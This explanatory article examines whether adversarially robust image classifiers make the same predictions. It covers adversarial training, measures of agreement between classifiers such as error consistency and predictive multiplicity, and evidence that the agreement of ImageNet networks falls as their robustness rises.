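# Do adversarially robust classifiers make the same predictions?

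## Robust classifiers and the claim that they converge

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "airliner". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Someone who knows the internal workings of an ordinary neural network can change its answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Adversarially robust classifiers are networks trained to resist such changes. A perfectly robust network would keep giving the correct answer under every change to the input up to a stated size, but real robust networks do this only for some inputs.

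Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, reported that robust networks of different designs develop similar internal features. If so, studying the internals of one robust network might also show researchers how others work. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the idea again and found that robust networks agree less often about ordinary photographs as they become more robust. To make sense of both results, it helps to know how a classifier turns a picture into an answer.

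### The parts of a classifier

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Most networks in this literature learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They usually take images 224 pixels on each side, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so each image is a list of 150,528 numbers.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. All the layers except the last form the feature extractor. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, follow the usual convention and define the representation of an input $x$, written $R(x)$, as the activations of the penultimate layer. It is a list of numbers too, usually far shorter than the image. The last layer, the classification layer, turns the representation into one score per class:

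$$z = W R(x) + b$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. The score for "tabby cat" is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 become probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

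A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for first place. For classes $i$ and $j$ the tie occurs where

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot R(x) + (b_i - b_j) = 0$$

with $w_i$ and $w_j$ the two rows of $W$. In the space of representations this is a flat surface. In the space of images it can bend and fold in complicated ways, because the feature extractor is not linear. The equation also shows that the position of the boundary depends on the weights of the classification layer as well as on the features. Two networks could have exactly the same $R(x)$ and still classify some images differently.

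### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who can change each value by at most ε can raise the score by $\varepsilon m n$ by moving every value in the direction that increases it. If $n$ is 150,528, every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5, which is enough to overturn almost any softmax probability. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because most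 of its effects cancel. This is why networks that handle noisy pictures well can still fail badly against deliberate changes.

The symbol ε (epsilon) stands for the largest change that the attacker may make, and it means little until one knows how to measure the change. Two measures are common:

- The L∞ limit caps the change to each individual value. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, no colour value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, but every value may move by that much.
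- The L2 limit caps the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can spread this allowance thinly or concentrate it.

If black is 0 and white is 1, an L2 limit of 3 lets an attacker turn three black pixels completely white. If the change is spread evenly over a whole ImageNet picture, the same limit allows about two brightness steps per value. Values of ε under the two measures are not comparable. Klabunde and colleagues used networks trained against L2 changes, and ε refers to L2 distance below unless stated otherwise.

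Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. The two can differ widely for an ordinary network. Klabunde and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer design, with a clean accuracy of 75.8%. Its accuracy falls to 26.0% under an attack with ε = 0.25, a twelfth of the allowance just described.

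Robust accuracy has to be reported with the attack used, because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one robust network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, under an L∞ limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Such figures are upper bounds on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

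### Adversarial training

The same paper set out the method that most later work on robust networks uses. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the limit:

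$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss the most. The outer minimization is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss small even under that perturbation. From here on, a model's robustness level means the ε that its developers used in this formula.

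Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise with a small change to each value.
3. Take a step of fixed size α in a direction that raises the loss. Under an L∞ limit, every value moves up or down by α. Under an L2 limit, the whole image moves a distance α along the gradient.
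4. If the new image lies more than ε from the original, move it back to the nearest permitted image. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

For the L∞ case one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. The training procedure then feeds the altered image to the network together with its original, correct label, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It makes fresh adversarial images throughout training, because the old ones lose their force as the weights change.

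To check whether such a crude search finds anything close to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it cannot rule out rare and much worse perturbations that a gradient search misses. Taking several steps matters, because networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε adapted to those particular attacks and had no resistance to PGD.

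Most of the ImageNet networks in the 2025 comparison come from a public collection that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained each design at several values of ε, using three PGD steps of size 2ε/3. Together, the three steps can move an image by 2ε, the full width of the permitted region.

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy. In Klabunde and colleagues' table, ResNet-50 falls from 75.8% at ε = 0 (ordinary training) to 70.4% at ε = 1 and 62.8% at ε = 3. The size of the drop depends on the architecture. Between ε = 0 and ε = 3, the small ResNet-18 loses almost 17 percentage points, while a ResNet-50 with layers four times as wide loses about 8. Robust networks therefore vary more in accuracy than ordinary ones do, and any comparison of their predictions has to account for this.

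Robust models are less accurate on unaltered pictures partly because adversarial training prevents them from using some useful information. Salman and colleagues give a toy case in which a single pixel distinguishes two classes. If the difference in that pixel is smaller than ε, an attacker can erase it, so a robust model cannot rely on it, however reliable it is in unaltered pictures. The size of the network also matters. Mądry and colleagues argue that a boundary that stays a certain distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images, and their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, assigned every picture to the same class.

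### The universality hypothesis and its modified form

The claim that robust classifiers converge rests on the intuition that fewer usable features might also mean fewer ways to solve the task. An older, broader version of the claim comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. This is the universality hypothesis, one of the paper's three deliberately speculative claims. In four vision networks of different design, they had found units that respond to curves and others that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of simple features.

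The modified universality hypothesis of Jones and colleagues is that robust models trained on the same task converge to similar solutions regardless of architecture (the arrangement of their layers), random starting weights or training settings. The hypothesis does not require ordinary models to converge.

Earlier work had made the idea plausible. Engstrom and colleagues described adversarial robustness as a "prior" on features, meaning a constraint the developer imposes before training. They could bring a picture's representation in an ordinary network very close to that of an unrelated picture with almost invisible changes, but in a robust network they had to change the picture a great deal to get close. Robust features also seem to be more widely useful. Salman and colleagues froze the feature extractors of their ImageNet networks and trained only a new last layer to classify CIFAR-10.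 Accuracy was 78.2% with features from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 93.7% with features from a ResNet-50 trained at an L∞ limit of 8/255, even though the robust network was 21 points less accurate on ImageNet itself.

None of this shows that two robust networks resemble each other, and "similar solutions" can mean several things. At least three parts of a classifier's behaviour could converge:

- **The input features used.** These are the properties of the picture that affect the network's output. One network might respond to an aeroplane's wings and another to its cockpit windows.
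- **The representation.** This is the pattern of activations that the feature extractor produces. Wings and cockpits tend to appear in the same photographs, so the two networks just described could have similar representations of ordinary pictures while depending on different parts of them.
- **The predictions.** These are the classes that come out at the end. Two classifiers that are nearly always right must nearly always agree, whatever happens inside them. Two classifiers with very similar representations can disagree wherever an image lies between their decision boundaries.

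The intended scope of the modified hypothesis is not entirely clear. The evidence in the 2022 paper concerns representations and the input features behind them. Its abstract goes further and calls robust training "a strong prior constraint on the functions that can be learned", and a function, in the usual sense, includes the output. Klabunde and colleagues read the hypothesis this broadly and take it to imply matching predictions. A defender of the narrower reading could accept their results on predictions and keep the claim about features.

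### Why the predictions matter

Universality appeals to interpretability researchers because it would save them work. Olah and colleagues imagine that, in the strongest case, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" once and apply it to every model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these do not change every year. Even if only the representations converged, that would save a good deal of work. But people often study a network to explain or predict particular decisions, and an explanation of one network's decisions does not apply to another network that decides differently.

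Convergence would make ensembles of robust classifiers less useful. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, by a vote or an average, and it gains accuracy only when the models make different mistakes. One common way to achieve this is to mix architectures. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 architectures and concludes that using a new one is a more efficient source of diversity than retraining an old one. If robust models converged whatever their architecture, mixing architectures would no longer help, and an ensemble of robust networks would need several times as much compute as a single network for little benefit.

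Whether robust models converge also matters to the people their predictions affect. Suppose a hospital can choose between two equally accurate scan-reading models, and one flags a patient's scan while the other does not. The patient's result then depends on a choice that can't be justified by accuracy. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and Klabunde and colleagues cite many studies that document it among ordinary models. If robust models converged fully, the patient would get the same result from any of them. Convergence of their representations alone would not be enough, because their last layers could still assign the scan to different classes.

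## How disagreement on individual inputs is measured

Two models with the same accuracy can misclassify different images, so accuracy figures can't show whether robust classifiers make the same predictions. Researchers have to compare the models' predictions on each input. They can summarize these comparisons with several different scores, and two scores can support opposite conclusions about the same models. The choice of score matters a lot for robust classifiers because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and accuracy limits how often two models can agree.

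### Comparing classes and comparing probabilities

The agreement rate is the share of inputs to which two models assign the same class, right or wrong. If models A and B give class $c$ the probabilities $p_{i,c}$ and $q_{i,c}$ on input $i$, then over $N$ inputs

$$\text{Agreement}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_c p_{i,c}=\arg\max_c q_{i,c}\right]$$

Each input scores 1 if both models rank the same class first and 0 otherwise, so the correct labels aren't needed. Disagreement is the share of inputs that score 0. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 similarity measures, notes that disagreement is also called "churn" and "jitter".

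An agreement rate doesn't measure how confident the models are. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of a small two-class task in which models make the same yes-or-no predictions but assign conflicting risks. A doctor who acts on the risk itself would count these models as disagreeing.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities of all the classes. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as $q$ departs from $p$. For each input one takes the average of the two models' distributions, $m_i=(p_i+q_i)/2$, and measures how far each model lies from it:

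$$\text{JSD}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m_i)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,m_i)\right]$$

With base-2 logarithms, the score runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for models that never assign any probability to the same class. In their 2025 comparison, Klabunde and colleagues reverse and rescale it so that 1 means identical.

JSD has the opposite weakness, because it can be close to zero even when two models choose different classes. Suppose model A gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%, while model B gives "cat" 49% and "dog" 51%. They choose different classes, but the JSD is only about 0.0003. If A gives "cat" 99% and B gives it 51%, they choose the same class, but the JSD is about 0.27. If agreement falls while JSD stays the same, more images may therefore lie near a tie. JSD can also rise without any change in agreement just because one model has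 become more confident.

### How accuracy limits agreement

Let model A have accuracy $a$ and model B accuracy $b$, and let $x$ be the share of inputs that both classify correctly. The models must agree on those inputs. They must disagree on the share $(a-x)+(b-x)$ where exactly one of them is right. Both are wrong on the remaining share, $1-a-b+x$, where they may or may not choose the same wrong class.

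Agreement is highest when the less accurate model is right only where the other is right too, and when all the joint errors match. Then $x=\min(a,b)$, and adding up the shares gives a ceiling of

$$1-|a-b|$$

It is lowest when the correct answers overlap as little as possible and no joint errors match. Two correct sets of sizes $a$ and $b$ must overlap by at least $a+b-1$ if that is positive, so the floor is

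$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)$$

(This needs at least three classes. With only two, models that are both wrong have to give the same answer.)

Between the floor and the ceiling lies the agreement one would expect if the two models made their errors independently. Both are right with probability $ab$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. If errors spread evenly over the $C-1$ wrong classes, two wrong answers match once in $C-1$ times, so the expected agreement is

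$$ab+\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{C-1}$$

The example below compares ResNet-50 with Wide ResNet-50-2 on ImageNet. The two models have the same depth, but the layers of Wide ResNet-50-2 are twice as wide. The accuracies come from Klabunde and colleagues, and the two agreement rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 62.83% |
| Clean accuracy, Wide ResNet-50-2 | 76.98% | 66.90% |
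| Ceiling | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Independent level | 58.4% | 42.0% |
| Floor | 52.8% | 29.7% |
| Agreement rate (invented) | 80% | 72% |
| Position between independent level and ceiling | 53% | 56% |
| Position between floor and ceiling | 59% | 64% |

The invented agreement rate falls by eight points, from 80% to 72%, but its position between the independent level and the ceiling rises slightly. Both models make more errors, which lowers the independent level by 16 points, from 58% to 42%. The agreement rate is now 30 points above the independent level, up from 22.

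Both readings are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. Someone who replaces one model with the other would see 28% of the answers change, compared with 20% before, and no correction alters that. The corrected figure is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether training has made the models more alike than their accuracies imply. That researcher should also consider the ceiling on agreement, which fell by only three points, so the wider accuracy gap did not force agreement down by eight. If the robust models had converged, agreement would have been close to 96%.

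The corrected figure depends on questionable assumptions. It treats errors as spread evenly over 999 classes, but a network that misses a tabby cat will usually choose another cat. If each wrong answer fell at random among four plausible alternatives, the independent level at ε = 3 would be 45% instead of 42%, and the two positions would be 52% and 53%. Independence is also unrealistic, because some pictures are so blurred or cluttered that nearly every model gets them wrong. Klabunde and colleagues call the scenario behind the floor unlikely, because the models' correct answers would have to overlap as little as possible and the models could never give the same wrong answer to an input. A change of two or three points on such a scale is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

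The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a min-max-normalised disagreement, which rescales the observed disagreement from 0 at its lowest possible value to 1 at its highest. For the invented figures, this score is 0.41 at ε = 0 and 0.36 at ε = 3, which is one minus the values in the last row of the table. The survey also describes a score that divides the disagreement by one model's error rate. This score depends on which model is chosen, and at ε = 0 it is 0.83 with ResNet-50 and 0.87 with Wide ResNet-50-2.

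### Error consistency: failing on the same inputs

Psychologists and doctors have long had to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance, and their usual tool is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent raters who use each answer as often as these two do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

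On ImageNet classes, kappa is almost the same as the raw agreement rate. If the models predict all 1,000 classes about equally often, $p_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.001, and an agreement rate of 80% becomes a kappa of 0.7998. The correction removes the agreement expected from random guessing, but not the agreement that arises because both models are accurate.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, solved this by applying kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong. They called the result error consistency. The observed term is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and the expected term depends only on the accuracies:

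$$p_{\text{exp}}=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

In an invented example, two models each classify 750 of 1,000 images correctly. Both are right on 650 images, both are wrong on 150, and each is the only one right on another 100. The observed share of images on which they are both right or both wrong is 0.80. The share expected if their errors were independent is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. Error consistency is therefore (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.175/0.375, or about 0.47.

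A value of 0.47 has no obvious meaning by itself. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, supply one. Imagine that model B copies model A's result with probability $p_{\text{copy}}$ and otherwise produces a right or wrong answer independently, with the same accuracy as A. The two results match whenever B copies, and they match at the chance rate when it does not:

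$$p_{\text{obs}}=p_{\text{copy}}+(1-p_{\text{copy}})\,p_{\text{exp}}$$

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives $\kappa=p_{\text{copy}}$. The invented models behave as if B copied 47% of A's results and produced the rest on its own. Two models trained separately on the same photographs can reach such a value without any copying, because the same photographs are hard for both.

The reading as a copying probability holds only if the accuracies match. Geirhos and colleagues presented error consistency as a score disentangled from accuracy, but Klein and colleagues prove that it is not fully so. If one model is always right and the other is not, error consistency is zero whatever the other model does. If both are always right, it is undefined. More generally, the ceiling on agreement also caps the observed share, so the highest possible error consistency is

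$$\kappa_{\max}=1-\frac{|a-b|}{a+b-2ab}$$

This affects comparisons between robust and ordinary models. ResNet-18 and the four-times-wide ResNet-50 have ImageNet accuracies of 69.8% and 77.9% at ε = 0, so their error consistency cannot exceed 0.79. At ε = 3, their accuracies are 53.1% and 69.7%, and the maximum falls to 0.66. A drop in their error consistency could therefore come entirely from the wider accuracy gap. For the better-matched pair in the table above, the maximum falls only from 0.97 to 0.91.

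Klein and colleagues show that when two classifiers have different accuracies, kappa equals the copying probability multiplied by a mismatch factor, which is 1 if the model being copied is right half the time. They therefore advise researchers who compare many networks with people to choose images that people classify correctly about half the time. Comparisons among robust networks have no such fixed reference, so the simplest remedy is to compare networks with similar accuracies.

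Klein and colleagues also mention a variant by Goel and colleagues that still compares the predicted classes but adjusts the chance level for the two accuracies. With the independent level from the previous section as the chance level, the invented agreement rates of 80% and 72% give kappas of 0.520 and 0.517. The small rise becomes a tiny fall because kappa is scaled to perfect agreement rather than to the highest attainable agreement. This suggests that the corrected agreement hardly changed.

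Ordinary networks can also have high error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers before 2020, on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures in which an object had the texture of a different one. In all three experiments, the networks were less accurate than people but more consistent with each other than people were. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero for two of the three kinds of picture. Attributing high consistency among robust models to their robustness would therefore require a comparison with ordinary models.

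### How uncertain the scores are

Researchers used to report error consistency as a single number. Klein and colleagues put a confidence interval around it with the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Record for each of the $N$ inputs whether each model was right, and keep the two results together as a pair.
2. Draw $N$ pairs at random with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
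3. Compute error consistency on the new sample.
4. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, which is roughly the gap between humans and machines in a well-known benchmark. The estimates were also too low on average when there were few inputs and accuracies were near 0% or 100%. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 inputs per classifier and accuracies of around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

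They then reanalysed a 2021 study that had ranked 52 networks by their consistency with people. The main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people, still held. But every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals. On Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have ranked second.

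Comparisons between classifiers have less of this problem, since a network can label thousands of images in minutes. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so 10,000 images should give an interval about 0.04 wide. But the bootstrap measures only how much the score varies with the choice of images, not how much it would change if someone trained the same two networks again from different starting weights. Pooling many pairs doesn't fully solve this, because seven networks form 21 pairs and each network appears in six of them, so one unusual network can shift the whole distribution.

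### Misclassification agreement: making the same mistake

Error consistency ignores which wrong class a model chooses. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two equally accurate systems, where one classifies bears as cats and the other classifies them as books. If they fail on the same pictures, their error consistency is perfect, but few people would say they make the same mistake.

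Their misclassification agreement looks only at inputs that both models get wrong. One builds a table with a row for each class that A might choose and a column for each class that B might choose, counts the joint errors in each cell, and computes kappa:

$$\text{MA}(A,B)=\frac{\tilde p_o-\tilde p_e}{1-\tilde p_e}$$

The observed term $\tilde p_o$ is the share of joint errors on which A and B predict the same wrong class. The chance term $\tilde p_e$ is the share expected if A and B made their predictions independently, each predicting every class as often as it does among the joint errors. Xu and colleagues compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, but the question may also be badly worded. Similarly, shared wrong answers on ImageNet could come from a tendency the models share or from a photograph with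 a doubtful label.

Two pairs of models can have the same agreement rate but make different errors. In the earlier example, two models are right together on 650 images and wrong together on 150. If they choose the same wrong class on 90 of the 150, their agreement rate is 74%. Since the errors fall over hundreds of classes, $\tilde p_e$ is close to zero and misclassification agreement is about 0.6. Another pair, also 75% accurate, might be right together on 700 images and wrong together on 200, with only 40 matching errors. The agreement rate is again 74%, but error consistency is 0.73 instead of 0.47 because the models fail on nearly the same images. Misclassification agreement is about 0.2 instead of 0.6 because they give different wrong answers on most of the images they both get wrong.

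Misclassification agreement needs many inputs that both models get wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used it together with error consistency on distorted pictures and found it less informative on the easiest ones, where there were very few errors to compare. Robust ImageNet models make enough errors that this is not a serious problem. The chance term is a bigger problem because it pools all the joint errors and so doesn't account for a tabby cat having only a few plausible wrong labels. If two models chose at random between the same two wrong cats for every missed tabby, they would match half the time, and their score would be far above the level expected by chance.

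### Predictive multiplicity: the choice among many models

The measures so far compare two models, but predictive multiplicity concerns all the models that a hospital or bank might reasonably have chosen. These are often called the Rashomon set. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) places two models in the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold on each of several performance metrics.

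It seems natural to require that robust classifiers have similar clean accuracy and similar robust accuracy before measuring how often they disagree. Few of the ImageNet networks that Klabunde and colleagues compare at ε = 3 would qualify. Their clean accuracies range from 53.1% to 69.7%, and only three of the seven, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and Wide ResNet-50-2, are within one percentage point of each other. These three also have robust accuracies within about a point of each other. Much of the disagreement between the other networks is between a better model and a worse one, and a hospital choosing between them would have a reason to prefer the better one.

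Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures for such sets. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which the models in the set conflict. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change when one model replaces another. In the form that the survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives, for a set $S$ of models,

$$\text{Ambiguity}(S)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{A,B\in S}\mathbf{1}[A(x_i)\neq B(x_i)]$$

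$$\text{Discrepancy}(S)=\max_{A,B\in S}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[A(x_i)\neq B(x_i)]$$

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. For ambiguity, the pair of models can differ between inputs, whereas discrepancy uses the same pair for all inputs. Instead of considering all pairs, some papers compare every model with the best one, as *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) does for ambiguity.

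Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. Suppose that ten models give the same answers, except that each departs from the others on its own separate 2% of the inputs. Any two models disagree on 4% of inputs, so discrepancy is 4%, but ambiguity is 20%. Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) summarizes their result and gives the discrepancy as just over 17%, with competing models at most one percentage point less accurate. Nearly half of the predictions depended on the choice of model, but switching to any single competing model would have changed at most about a sixth of them.

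Adding a model to the set can never lower ambiguity, so comparisons across robustness levels need sets of the same size. Klabunde and colleagues list five ImageNet networks at ε = 0.25 and seven at ε = 3, and the two extra networks could raise ambiguity by themselves. Marx and colleagues searched for models that would change as many predictions as possible. That search cannot be exhaustive for large image networks, so the ambiguity of a handful of trained networks is only a lower bound on the true value.

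### Flagging single inputs

Ambiguity describes a whole dataset, but someone deciding whether to trust one prediction needs a score for that input. Label entropy is a simple one. It is zero if every model predicts the same class and grows as the predictions spread over more classes. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues also describes Rashomon capacity, which uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the classes. It ranges from 1, when all models give identical outputs, to the number of classes, when every class has a model that predicts it with complete confidence.

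These scores use the models' predictions at a single input. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, argue that this can make agreement seem more reliable than it is. In their example, ten admissions models all accept one applicant, so a score based on that applicant alone would show perfect agreement, but five of the models would reject a nearly identical applicant whose grade average was 0.01 lower.

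Their method, RAD, therefore tests several models on many slightly altered versions of the input. The answers form a table with one row per version and one column per model, and RAD derives two scores from it. Model-space consistency measures how far the models agree with each other across the versions. Feature-space consistency measures how far each model keeps its own answer as the input changes. Together they separate four situations:

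| | Each model keeps its answer nearby | Models change their answers nearby |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | The prediction is stable | The models share a boundary, and the input lies on it |
| **Models disagree** | Each model is stable, but they place the boundary differently | Both kinds of instability occur |

Singh and colleagues compute the scores with Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that works better when almost all the answers are the same. If 98% of the entries are "accept" and the rest are scattered at random, a kappa-style correction gives a score near 0, while AC1 gives about 0.96. They used 25 decision trees and 100 nearby points per input. In the artificial datasets, 94.7% of inputs were stable in both respects, compared with 83.4% in the real ones. Among the other inputs, the two scores were only weakly correlated, which supports keeping them separate. When used to choose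 which predictions to withhold, the method performed about as well as existing approaches, so its main advantage is the diagnosis.

RAD gets its nearby points by blending the input with similar training examples, not by changing it adversarially, and RAD has not been shown to work on robust ImageNet networks. The four situations are still useful for thinking about those networks. If adversarial training has made two models stable around an image and they disagree about it, they also disagree about every image within ε of it, and the case belongs in the lower left cell. At least one of the models is then stable but wrong, so it is not robust in the full sense, which also requires the correct class.

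Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine the same two measures, the margin of an ensemble's combined prediction and the variability of each member's predictions near the input, into a single consistency score. They send the case to a human expert if the score is too low. They count two kinds of failure, wrong predictions that nobody checks and correct ones that take up an expert's time. In their experiments with language models, ensembles left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked than single models did, but referred moderately more cases to experts. They also prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the models behave, that small ensembles come to flag the same cases as the full set of acceptable models as more members and nearby samples are added.

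Banerjee and colleagues stress that agreement does not imply correctness. A case on which every model makes the same stable error will pass both tests. Such cases would become more common if robust classifiers converged on the same errors, and an auditor who relied on disagreement would then have less warning.

### Choosing a measure

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues recommends using several output measures, including some that correct for chance and for error rates. For robust classifiers, the raw agreement rate should still be reported because it describes how often users would see the models make the same prediction. The limits that the models' accuracies place on agreement should appear next to it, because the raw rate alone cannot show whether agreement fell only because the models became less accurate.

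| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How often would replacing one model with another change the class? | Agreement rate | Its possible range depends on both accuracies |
| Do the models agree more than their accuracies imply? | Agreement relative to the independent level and ceiling | Small changes depend on the assumptions |
| Do the models assign similar probabilities? | JSD | It can be tiny even if the class changes |
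| Do the models fail on the same inputs? | Error consistency | Accuracies should match, and it needs a confidence interval |
| Do they choose the same wrong class? | Misclassification agreement | It needs many joint errors |
| How many inputs depend on which model someone chose? | Ambiguity | It grows with the number of models |
| How many answers could one replacement change? | Discrepancy | It depends on the most different pair |
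| Should an expert check this prediction? | Scores that combine model disagreement with local instability | Models can agree on a stable error |

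## Predictions compared as training robustness rises

Klabunde and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether robust classifiers make the same predictions. They ran pairs of networks of several designs on the same ordinary images and computed each pair's agreement rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence. They found that agreement falls as ε rises, but this result needs closer examination because the networks also became less accurate and a few have oddly low accuracies.

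### The networks and the pairs

All the networks are convolutional, meaning they build features by sliding small filters across the image. The ImageNet networks use seven architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They range from 11.7 million to 223.4 million weights. The networks for ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, use four of these architectures, and those for CIFAR-10 use versions of all seven. The study includes no vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks.

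The robustness levels are ε = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. On CIFAR-10 they stop at 1 because the images are much smaller, so the same L2 limit allows a larger change to each pixel. Salman and colleagues' public collection lacked some of the ImageNet networks, so Klabunde and colleagues trained those using the collection's settings. The networks therefore differ in architecture and in the random choices made during training, but hardly at all in training method.

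The experiment compares each network only with others that have the same ε and training data. It can therefore show whether networks become more similar to one another as they all become more robust, but not whether a robust ResNet-50 still resembles an ordinary one.

The published list of ImageNet networks has no ResNeXt-50 at ε = 0.25 and no DenseNet-161 at ε = 0.25 or 0.5. If the comparison used every listed network, it had 21 pairs at ε = 0, 1 and 3, but only 10 at ε = 0.25 and 15 at ε = 0.5. Part of any change between neighbouring values of ε could therefore come from the change in architectures.

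### Agreement falls and the divergence scores spread out

The networks' average agreement rate on ordinary images fell as ε rose. If robust training pushed all networks towards one solution, agreement should have risen. Klabunde and colleagues plot the distributions of agreement rates and give no averages in the text, but they describe agreement between highly robust networks as much lower than the networks' accuracies would allow.

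The Jensen-Shannon divergence, by contrast, varies more between pairs as ε rises, so some pairs of robust networks assign fairly similar probabilities and others do not. Klabunde and colleagues take this as further evidence that predictions do not converge. It is weaker evidence than the fall in agreement, because a wider spread doesn't mean that the typical pair's predictions have become less similar.

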